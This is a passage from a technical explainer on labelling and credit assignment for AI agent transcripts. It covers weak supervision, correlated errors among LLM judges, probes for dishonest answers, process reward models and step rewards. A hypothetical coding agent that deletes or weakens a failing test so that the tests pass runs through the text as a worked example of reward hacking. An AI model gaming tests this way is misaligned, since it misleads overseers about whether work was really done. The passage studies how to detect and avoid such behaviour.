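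Christiano and colleagues also selected clips automatically. They trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random, and they call the method a crude approximation. It also can't find a mistake that all three models make.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

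A developer may have several cheap, unreliable labellers instead of one careful reviewer. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) use programs called labelling functions, each of which votes on the label of an example and may be wrong or abstain. A labelling function might search for certain words, look something up in a database or run another model. Because no correct labels are available, the developer has to work out from the votes alone how far to trust each function.

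Suppose the developer collects steps in which the agent edits a test, and about half of these edits weaken it. Three functions vote on each edit:

- a count rule checks whether the test makes fewer comparisons than before;
- a phrase rule searches the agent's reasoning for wording such as "make the test pass";
- a small LLM judge reads the edit.

A vote is +1 for "weakened" and −1 for "fine". The product of two votes is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. Over many edits, the average product is 0.48 for the count rule and the phrase rule (74% agreement), 0.40 for the count rule and the judge (70%), and 0.30 for the phrase rule and the judge (65%).

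Let Y be the true label, also coded +1 or −1, and let aᵢ be the accuracy of function i. The product of its vote and Y is +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages

mᵢ = aᵢ − (1 − aᵢ) = 2aᵢ − 1

If two functions make their errors independently, the average product of their votes is the product of their m values, because Y · Y is always 1. With the functions numbered in the order of the list, this gives three equations:

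m₁m₂ = 0.48

m₁m₃ = 0.40

m₂m₃ = 0.30

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives m₁² = 0.48 · 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so m₁ = 0.8. Then m₂ = 0.6 and m₃ = 0.5. The accuracies are (1 + mᵢ)/2, or 90% for the count rule, 80% for the phrase rule and 75% for the judge.

Ratner and colleagues use a more flexible method, maximum likelihood, which searches for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable. It also handles abstentions. The three equations are a simple special case of their model.

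Knowing the accuracies lets the developer weigh the votes. If the count rule votes "weakened" and the other two vote "fine", the probability that the edit weakened the test is

(0.9 · 0.2 · 0.25) / (0.9 · 0.2 · 0.25 + 0.1 · 0.8 · 0.75) = 0.43

The edit enters the training data as 43% "weakened" and 57% "fine", and a detector learns from these probabilities. A majority vote would record only "fine". If all three functions vote "weakened", the probability of "weakened" is 99%.

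Ratner, Bach and Ré's group later turned the method into software. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with labelling functions, and these models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. On several real data sets, the results were on average within 3.6% of those from large hand-labelled collections.

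The calculation depends on several conditions besides independence:

- **Balanced classes.** The simple model assumes that half of the examples are positive. The three equations hold without this if the other conditions are met, but the 43% doesn't. If only 1% of edits weakened a test, the same three votes would mean a probability below 1%.
- **Symmetric errors.** Each function must be equally accurate on positive and negative examples. Three useless functions that always vote "fine" agree on everything, so the equations give each an accuracy of 100%. If 1% of edits are bad, their true accuracy is 99% and their recall is zero.
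- **Better than chance.** The values −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5 solve the equations too, so the votes would look the same if the functions were right only 10%, 20% and 25% of the time. The developer has to assume that they are right more often than wrong.

The estimates can also be imprecise. With 1,000 edits, the average of 0.30 has a sampling error of about 0.03. If the average had come out as 0.25 by chance, the count rule's estimated accuracy would have been 94% instead of 90%.

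### Judges that make the same mistakes

Of the conditions, LLM judges are most likely to violate independence. Suppose the three voters are two LLM judges, each 80% accurate, that make exactly the same mistakes, and a simple rule that is 75% accurate and makes its mistakes independently. The average product is 1 for the two judges and 0.30 for either judge with the rule. The equations then give both judges an accuracy of 100% and the rule only 65%. The judges' shared mistakes raise their estimated accuracy and reduce the rule's influence.

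Real judges don't overlap this completely, but the overlap is large. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine LLM judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Some of the 51 may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would make the judges look more alike than they are. If the correlation stayed at 0.391, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent judges.

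Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two models from different companies with no publicly known connection. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so more accurate judges are not necessarily more independent.

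The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but counting votes can't identify which one. These models were answering questions rather than judging transcripts, so the figures may differ for judges.

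*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such shared errors to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. Ratner and colleagues' model accounts for similarity between two labelling functions if developers declare it. Similarity is easy to declare for two rules that search for nearly the same words, but developers usually can't tell how much training data two commercial models share. A small set of correct labels is more informative. In the example with identical judges, hand-labelling 50 edits would reveal about ten mistakes by judges that appeared to make none.

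### Training with a handful of bad examples

For serious faults, a developer may have only a few confirmed cases and thousands of harmless examples. Many would discard most of the harmless examples to balance the classes. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether keeping them works better. They trained probes to recognise spam emails and a language model's dishonest answers. Each email or answer had a single label, so it corresponds to one labelled excerpt of a transcript.

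The probes were trained on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or a larger set (1,750 negative emails or 340 honest answers). The table shows the average gain from using the larger set, for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
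| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

Extra negatives are therefore most useful for ranking when positives are very scarce. The benefit did not clearly carry over to a new type of text. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages, the probes trained with 1 to 10 positives and many negatives had an AUROC 0.012 higher but a recall 0.031 lower than the probes trained on balanced data.

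They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style instead of the features of spam.

The tasks were easier than most monitoring tasks. Spam is a familiar concept to language models, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly. Their negatives also had reliable labels, whereas in a real collection the thousands of "harmless" examples are often unreviewed. Suppose a developer has five confirmed bad steps and uses 2,000 unreviewed steps as negatives. If 0.5% of the unreviewed steps are bad, the negatives contain ten bad steps, twice as many as the positives. Elkan and Noto's result implies that an ideal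 classifier would still rank the steps correctly if the five were a random sample of all the bad ones, but the first five that someone notices are probably the most conspicuous.

### Labels on single tokens

The smallest part that anyone can label is a token. In a short experiment in the forum post *Try training token-level probes*, Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the exact tokens that made each of about 100 short answers false. A probe trained on these labels often flagged only the false word. It also classified complete statements better than a probe trained on averaged activations, although it was trained on 114 statements and the other probe on more than 600. The two probes were tested on different data, so some of the advantage may be luck. In a quick trial, the token-level probe did not transfer reliably to statements in another format.

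The labels needed a lot of cleaning. Haiku left out tokens in about 10% of the answers and marked no errors in about 30%, although every answer was false. Some errors also have no clear position. In "The human heart has two chambers", the wrong word is "two", but a probe that reads the activations at "two" does so before "chambers" appears.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used token labels on a larger scale to train a detector called TokenHD. They produced the labels for its training data, solutions to maths problems by GPT-4o-mini, in four stages:

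1. Four language models read each solution, several times each, and copied out the passages they considered wrong.
2. Another model corrected these copies until they matched the original text exactly, which succeeded for 98% of passages on average.
3. Every token in a marked passage got the label 1 and every other token got 0. Averaging over the repeated readings gave each token a score between 0 and 1.
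4. A weighted average combined the scores from the four models. The weights were those that best reproduced reference labels on a small separate set.

The weights come from reference labels, so this method doesn't have to infer each model's accuracy from agreement among the models. Weighting the average of the four models' labels raised its F1 against the reference labels from 60.2 to 78.2. Wrong tokens were rare, so training also gave them more weight than correct ones.

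On faulty solutions from four maths benchmarks, the largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, reached a token-level F1 of 64 to 69. The best of the four labelling models, o4-mini, reached 68 to 76, but it has to write out an analysis, whereas the detector scores the tokens directly. In sound solutions, this detector wrongly flagged 1% to 4% of tokens. On programming tasks, its F1 was 41 to 49 until Min and colleagues added code to the training data, which raised it to 70 to 74.

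GPT-5 and o3 produced the reference labels, so these scores measure agreement with two other language models rather than with people. Human raters gave the maths annotations 4.63 out of 5 for quality, which is reassuring, but it is easier to approve a marked error than to find one that every model missed. OpenAI developed both reference models and two of the four labelling models, so they may share some errors. Min and colleagues also left out solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error that the models could find, and these are probably among the hardest cases.

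Another problem with giving every token in a wrong passage the same label is that the first token can be much easier to detect than the rest. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) tested simple signals, such as how uncertain the model was when it chose each token, on marked passages in answers from four older models. The best signals had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for the first token of a false passage, but did little better than chance for later tokens. Once a model has written a wrong first name, for example, it may be quite certain of the surname that goes with it. A detector that flags only the first token of an eight-token error gets one hit and seven misses in a token-level score, even though it has shown the reader where the error begins.

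## Working out which steps earned a good or bad result

A program can check in seconds whether the tests pass at the end of the invoice run, but training on that one result changes how likely the agent is to repeat each of its 200 steps. The developer needs a rule for dividing the result among the steps, which is known as the credit assignment problem. In this section, a high score means a good step, the opposite of a fault detector's scores.

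### The same credit for every step

The simplest rule gives every step the same credit. A widely used example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Its credit is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards)

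Every token in the attempt gets this same credit. Training makes the tokens more likely if the credit is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the agent attempts the invoice task eight times. One attempt passes because the agent repairs the program, another because it deletes the failing test, and six fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of the two passing attempts therefore gets a credit of 1.73, whether the agent repaired the program or deleted the test, and every token of the six failing attempts gets −0.58.

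The rule assumes that if the whole is good or bad, so are its parts. This amounts to copying the transcript's label to every step, and it leads to the same kind of mistake.

Shared credit can still teach the model something, because the mistakes partly cancel over many attempts. If the agent opens the same file in all eight attempts, and the attempts are equally long, the credits for that step add up to zero. Only steps that are more common in passing attempts gain credit overall. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a related finding that GRPO gives credit to steps as a side effect of comparing attempts within a group.

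This sorting takes a lot of data, since each result also depends on all the other steps. If a choice raises the chance of success from 25% to 35%, a developer needs about 170 attempts with the choice and 170 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. An attempt's length can also affect how much blame each token gets. DeepSeekMath's formula divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a token in a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens gets half as much blame as one in a failed attempt of 1,000.

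*VeriGate* (2026) points out that the model also learns nothing from a group in which all attempts get the same reward, because every credit is zero. If the agent solves a task 1% of the time, all attempts fail in 92% of groups of eight, and would still fail in 53% of groups of 64, the size DeepSeekMath used. DeepSeekMath's outputs were at most 1,024 tokens long, so its success on maths problems is weak evidence that the method would work on transcripts with hundreds of steps.

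### Correct answers from faulty steps

An **outcome reward model** learns from labels on final results, while a **process reward model** learns from labels on steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines process reward models so that an outcome reward model is a trivial case, in which the entire output counts as one step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of label on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version of the language model learned from its own solutions that reached the correct answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, which gave it examples of good steps but no labels on the steps it wrote itself.

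They also trained both kinds of reward model to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. For the outcome model, a program labeled solutions by comparing their final answers with the reference answers. For the process model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The last column of the table gives the share of solutions with correct final answers that contained at least one wrong step.

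| What the language model learned from | How one solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
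| Scores of an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

In the first two rows, the share of wrong answers is nearly the same, but the model that learned from final answers reached correct answers through faulty steps much more often. In one problem, a character goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the model had to find how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. A program that checks only the answer would reward every step of this solution.

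The last column is imprecise because it rests on 200 solutions per model and on raters who often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. So the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is no evidence that the process reward model was better than the outcome one. The process model also started as a copy of the trained outcome model, so its results don't come from step labels alone.

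The outcome reward model was trained to predict whether the final answer was correct, but it agreed with those labels only 77% of the time and with the human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, a bad step can cause a good result, as when an agent manipulates a user into giving a high rating. Labelling individual actions gives the agent less reason to manipulate the user, because it isn't rewarded for an action's later effects on the rating.

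Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people check every step of the solutions they used to train a reward model. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% over outcome labels, which also reward solutions that reach the right answer by luck. They tested on MATH, a set of competition problems that is harder than GSM8K. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Math-Shepherd* that outcome labels do comparatively well on GSM8K because its solutions need fewer steps. This is plausible, since a shorter solution has fewer places for an error, but the difference in difficulty could also contribute.

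### Estimating a step's value by trying again

Wang, Li and colleagues developed a method for labeling steps without paying people to do it. The method defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model, called the completer, continues the solution from that step several times, and a program checks each final answer. These continuations are often called rollouts.

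Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed after step 3 of a solution, and 2 of 8 succeed after step 4. A **soft label** is the share that succeed, so step 3 gets 0.75 and step 4 gets 0.25. The drop suggests an error at step 4. A **hard label** is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so both steps get 1, which hides the possible error.

The sampling error of a share p from n independent continuations is

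√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 · 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15

If eight continuations are sampled after each step, and the share that succeed falls from 0.75 after one step to 0.25 after the next, the standard error is about 0.15 for each share and about 0.22 for the difference. Even if the true chance of success were 50% after both steps, a fall of at least 0.50 would occur about 4% of the time. A 200-step transcript has 199 pairs of neighbouring steps, so we would expect seven or eight such falls even if the chance of success stayed at 50% throughout. Halving the standard error takes 32 continuations per step instead of eight.

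Rollouts also take a lot of compute when transcripts are long. Running eight continuations from every step of the invoice run would add about 159,000 steps, roughly the same number as in 800 complete runs. Before each continuation, the developer would have to restore the project's files to their state at that step. Maths solutions are much shorter and have no files to restore.

To check the labels, Wang, Li and colleagues annotated 160 steps by hand. With four continuations by a large completer, 86% of the hard labels were correct. Accuracy fell with more continuations, probably because the completer had more chances to reach the right answer by luck after a wrong step. If the completer recovers from an error 10% of the time, a wrong step has a 34% chance of getting the label 1 with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. The training labels came from eight continuations by a smaller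 model, so they may have been less than 86% accurate.

The method nevertheless worked well for its purpose. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, after different kinds of training.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| With an outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| With step rewards from rollouts | 84.1% | 33.0% |

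Rollouts can't correct a wrong outcome label. Suppose the agent deletes the failing test at step 140 of the invoice run. Two of eight continuations pass the remaining tests when started just before that step, and all eight pass when started just after it. The soft label rises from 0.25 to 1, so the deletion looks like the best step in the transcript. Equal credit would have given the deletion no more reward than any of the other 199 steps.

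### Future success and present correctness

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to build a process reward model this way at Alibaba's Qwen team, with disappointing results. They argue that rollouts measure the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. A completer may correct a wrong step and reach the right answer, or may make its own mistake after a sound one. If it succeeds in 10% of continuations, eight tries have a 57% chance of producing at least one success, which gives the step a hard label of 1. That chance is the same whether the step is wrong but easy to repair or sound but part of a very hard problem.

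One study compared three sources of step labels and tested the resulting reward models in two ways. On ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. In the other test, the reward model chooses the best of eight solutions, and its choice is scored only on the final answer.

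| Source of the step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The sources rank in opposite order on the two tests. Human labels were best for finding errors, despite being fewer, and rollouts were slightly better for choosing answers. None of the three models beat a majority vote over the eight answers (66.2%). The human-labelled solutions came from another data set, so only comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the labels.

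Results by difficulty support the criticism. On the easy GSM8K problems, the model trained on rollouts had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 against 68.2. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems, it scored 19.8 against 44.3. One reason is false alarms. On OlympiadBench, another hard set, it passed only 41.3% of the sound solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. This pattern would arise if completers often fail on hard problems even after a correct step.

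Judging a model by the answers of the solutions it chooses also hides its inability to check steps. On ProcessBench solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty steps, a published reward model from *Math-Shepherd* identified the error in 13.9% of cases, averaged over the four problem sets, and one that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels did so in 38.2%. Several published process reward models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so they were largely judging the answer.

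Zhang and colleagues improved the data by keeping only solutions for which the rollouts and an LLM judge agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the examples, and a model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, reached 87.9 as a judge without this training, though it has to write out its reasoning for each solution. Asking a strong model directly therefore seems a better way to label the correctness of maths steps than inferring it from rollouts.

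### Step scores from models trained on outcomes

Rollouts are unnecessary if a model can predict how often they would succeed. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is correct. The verifier scores the solution after every step, and training minimises the squared difference between each score and the outcome. If 75% of solutions that begin the same way succeed, the score that minimises this error for that beginning is 0.75, so a well-trained verifier estimates the chance of success without generating new continuations.

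A large relative fall in the score marks the first error. In the earlier example, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.25, or by 67%. The saving is considerable, but the scores still measure future success, and they can also be wrong if the verifier has learned too little from similar solutions.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gets step scores from the formula for the outcome reward. The method starts with two copies of a language model. One of them, the reference model, stays fixed, and the other learns from outcome labels. The reward for a solution y is

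r(y) = log(P(y) / P_ref(y))

where P(y) is the probability that the trained copy gives to the text and P_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Adding up the terms for one step gives that step's implicit reward.

Suppose a solution has four steps, and the ratios of the two probabilities are 1.2, 1.5, 0.2 and 1.1. Their logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, −1.61 and 0.10, which add up to about −0.93. The third step gets nearly all the blame, although nobody has labelled it. However, the outcome label applies only to the total, so any four numbers with the same total would fit it equally well. How the total is divided among the steps depends on what the model has learned from other solutions.

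On MATH, such models outperformed the study's baselines, and adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* did not improve them further. Cui and colleagues apply the idea during training in a method called PRIME. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes PRIME as deriving dense step rewards from the model's attempts and their outcome labels, without separate annotation.

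Two published reward models that use implicit rewards did less well in independent tests by Zhang and colleagues. Both had an F1 of about 31 on ProcessBench, close to the model from *Math-Shepherd* and far below the 56.5 of the model trained on human labels. They also chose the correct answer less often (61.6% and 62.0%) than a majority vote did. An ordinary outcome reward model with 72 billion parameters located errors better than several models built for that purpose, with an F1 of 38.9 when it scored solutions step by step. It was about ten times as large, which may explain some of the difference.

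### Reward learning as multiple-instance learning

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, noticed that learning step rewards from one score per run is a multiple-instance problem. The run is the whole, its steps are the parts, and the label is the run's total reward. Most earlier reward models, including the one Christiano and colleagues trained on pairs of clips, treat this total as a sum of independent step rewards. Early and colleagues let the reward for a step depend on what happened before it:

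G = R(s₀, a₀, h₁) + R(s₁, a₁, h₂) + … + R(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁, h_T)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and T is the number of steps. The hidden state h is a running memory, which each step updates:

hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The model has to learn both the rewards R and the update rule δ from the totals. In the invoice run, such a memory could record whether the user had given permission to delete the test, so the same deletion would get a different reward depending on an earlier message.

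They tested the method on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent earns a reward for reaching a treasure only if it has first collected a key, but the situation sₜ contains only the agent's position. The table compares three models by mean squared error on this task, where lower is better.

| Model | Error on the total | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each step without memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
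| Predicts the total from its memory; step rewards are differences between successive predictions | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Predicts each step reward with a memory, then adds them up | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The second model was best at predicting totals but hardly better than the memoryless one at predicting step rewards. Early and colleagues note that taking differences between predictions often gives poor step rewards, probably because training never uses those differences. *AutoPSV* also uses differences between successive predictions, so its labels may have the same weakness, although it trains the verifier on every partial solution, not just complete ones. The third model predicts rewards and adds them up during training, which worked much better here.

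The tasks ran for 100 to 500 steps, about the length of a real agent transcript. But a program calculated all the labels from a known reward function, and the labels were exact totals, which carry much more information than "pass" or "fail". When Early and colleagues swapped some labels between runs to imitate human mistakes, accuracy fell. In nearly all comparisons, though, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best model did as badly as the memoryless model with correct labels.

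### Why adding step scores rewards padding

After each step is scored, the developer has to combine the scores. Suppose a reward model gives the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the third step is wrong. The table compares this solution with a padded version and with a sound three-step solution.

| Rule | Faulty (0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9) | Faulty, plus four padding steps at 0.9 | Sound (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
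|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The sum is higher for the faulty solution than for the sound one because the faulty one has an extra step, and padding more than doubles its score. The mean is higher for the sound solution, but padding still raises the faulty solution's score. A sum is suitable only if more steps are better, as with a running robot's strides.

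*Stop Summation* (2025) shows this happening in training. When the researchers summed step rewards, the language model learned to write only thinking steps, which scored high, and never solved the problem. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Under a sum, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so the steps of the faulty solution get 2.9, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.9. Under the minimum, the first three steps each get 0.2, the lowest score from that step onward, so padding the solution with high-scoring steps earns nothing.

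Using the minimum also penalizes sound steps that come before an error. In a training example from the study, it lowered the probability of every step, with the largest drop for the first incorrect step. DeepSeekMath's version with step rewards keeps the sum but first subtracts the average step score, so only steps that score above average raise the total, though these could still include easy steps.

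Multiplying the step scores does not reward padding, but it can severely penalize length. A run of 200 sound steps, each scored 0.99, has a product of 0.13, which is lower than that of the four-step solution with an error. Taking the minimum avoids this, but a single false alarm is enough to give a long run a low score, and an error keeps the score low even if a later step corrects it.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, taking the product or minimum is reasonable. Scores from rollouts already predict the final result, so multiplying them counts the same information repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for models trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or an LLM judge.

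### When outcome labels are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that learning from outcomes need not take far more data than learning from step labels, though the results so far might suggest otherwise. They prove, as their main theorem, that under standard assumptions about data coverage, reinforcement learning from outcome labels is statistically no harder than from step labels, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

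Coverage means, roughly, that the collected runs include enough examples of the situations and actions that a good agent would go through. Covering each option at each step can be enough to learn from labels on complete runs, although the usual worry is that such labels require coverage of complete runs. With two options at each of 200 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible runs, too many for any data set to cover, but only 400 pairs of a step and an option. If the result is the sum of the options' separate effects, a few thousand runs with randomly chosen options can be enough to estimate all the effects, because each option appears in about half of the runs.

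The theorem has several limits in practice:

- **Polynomial factors can be large.** For 200 steps, a factor equal to the number of steps squared is 40,000. This is tiny compared with 10⁶⁰ but could still be unaffordable.
- **Coverage can fail.** If an agent never tries an honest repair of the invoice program, no number of outcome labels can show that it would work.
- **Statistical difficulty is not the only kind.** The theorem concerns how much data is needed, and a given training method may use its data poorly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suspect that any gap seen in experiments comes from such algorithmic limitations.
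- **The outcome has to be the real goal.** An agent can do well by its outcome labels and still take faulty steps or delete tests.

The theorem is compatible with the findings of Uesato and colleagues. Their models reached similar shares of correct answers with or without human solutions to imitate, but differed in their reasoning, which the outcome labels did not measure.

A second theorem shows that if the developer has a verifier or can run continuations, an agent's **advantages** can serve as optimal step rewards. An action's advantage is how much it changes the expected result compared with the agent's average action at that point. In the rollout example, the estimated advantage of step 4 is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50. *Math-Shepherd* instead labels each step with the expected result after it, not the change. If step 5 is sound but can't repair the damage, it also gets a soft label of 0.25,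 although its advantage is zero.

### Step rewards for long agent runs

In 2026, many researchers tried to assign credit to an agent's steps more precisely without human step labels. A common approach compares attempts in which the agent reaches the same situation and then takes different actions. This can single out one action, but the result also depends on everything the agent does afterwards, and few attempts reach exactly the same situation.

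Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, therefore combine step credit with the credit for the whole run. The weight on the step credit is, in essence,

variance in results due to the action / total variance in results

If the action accounts for a quarter of the variance and later events for the rest, the step credit gets a weight of 0.25. When results depend almost entirely on later luck, the method gives all steps nearly equal credit. It improved on the baselines with three language models in simulated text environments for household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld).

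*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes the two kinds of credit, but sets the mixture at each step according to how unlikely the response was under the model's own probabilities. This adds almost no computation, because the program already has those probabilities. The method had the highest average success among those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. However, an agent's uncertainty is only an indirect sign of how much a step mattered, since an agent that has learned to delete tests may do so with high confidence.

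Other methods work backwards from the result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to re-estimate each step's value once the outcome is known. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each part of the earlier text, to trace which steps were relevant to the final response. It rewards those steps if the final step did better than a running average and penalises them otherwise. On ScienceWorld, this improved results at every checkpoint and used 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. An ablation showed that the gain depended on how the method assigned rewards to steps, not on accumulating more of them.

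Crediting individual steps seems to help agents succeed more often when a program can reliably check success. The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from researchers testing their own methods in simulated environments, where tasks are far simpler than repairing real software. A higher success rate also doesn't show that the right steps got the credit. Testing that would require people to label the steps in long agent runs, and experts often disagree about which step was decisive.

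For the invoice run, better credit assignment could make matters worse. All of these methods start from the final result, and the deletion did cause the tests to pass, so the more accurately a method identifies what earned the reward, the more strongly it reinforces deleting tests. *TRCA* (2026) adds information from outside the result by scoring steps against a rubric as well as recording whether the task succeeded. If the rubric prohibited altering the tests, step 140 would lose credit even though the tests pass. However, someone has to think of that rule before training starts, and the scorer has to recognise every way of breaking it.

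## Estimating how often a system fails from a small labelled sample

A developer who suspects that training has taught an agent to delete tests needs to know how often it does so. The simplest way is to have people read a random sample of complete transcripts and count the positive (faulty) ones. When transcripts are long, people can read only a few of them, or only part of each, and both make the count harder to interpret.

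### What excerpts can measure

Suppose a reviewer reads ten random steps from each 200-step transcript. If a transcript contains a single bad step, she has a 10/200 = 5% chance of seeing it. If 20% of transcripts contain a single bad step, only 0.20 · 0.05 = 1% of her excerpts will include one.

Multiplying the 1% by 20 gives the correct share of bad transcripts only if no transcript has more than one bad step. If each bad transcript has 20 bad steps at random places, a ten-step excerpt from it includes at least one 66% of the time. Finding a bad step in 1% of excerpts would then mean that only 1.5% of transcripts are bad.

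The excerpts still limit the possible share of bad transcripts. It is at least the share of bad excerpts and at most the average number of bad steps per transcript, which is 200 times the share of bad steps. In the first case, 1% of excerpts and 0.1% of steps are bad, so between 1% and 20% of transcripts are bad. Sampling error widens this range.

Excerpts work much better when the score for the whole output is an average over its parts. For *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), three annotators judged every clause of 120 summaries, most of them written by language models, of stories and biomedical articles. A summary's score was the share of its clauses that the source supported. These scores varied less between annotators than ratings of whole summaries did, with an average standard deviation of 7.8 instead of 14.0 on a 100-point scale.

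Krishna and colleagues then recalculated the scores from random subsets of the clauses. With half the clauses, the ranking of the summaries had a Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking from all the clauses. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.78 means about 89% of pairs kept their order, ignoring ties. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%, close to the 41% expected from halving a random sample. On the biomedical summaries, labelling 30% of the clauses or fewer gave scores that varied more than ratings of whole summaries.

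The rankings agree partly because the labels on the chosen half count towards both scores. The summaries also averaged only a little over 200 words. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial annotation may miss the problems in summaries with very few errors. They did not consider this a problem for the systems of the time, which made many errors, but it is a problem for a developer looking for a single deleted test.

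### Several excerpts from one transcript

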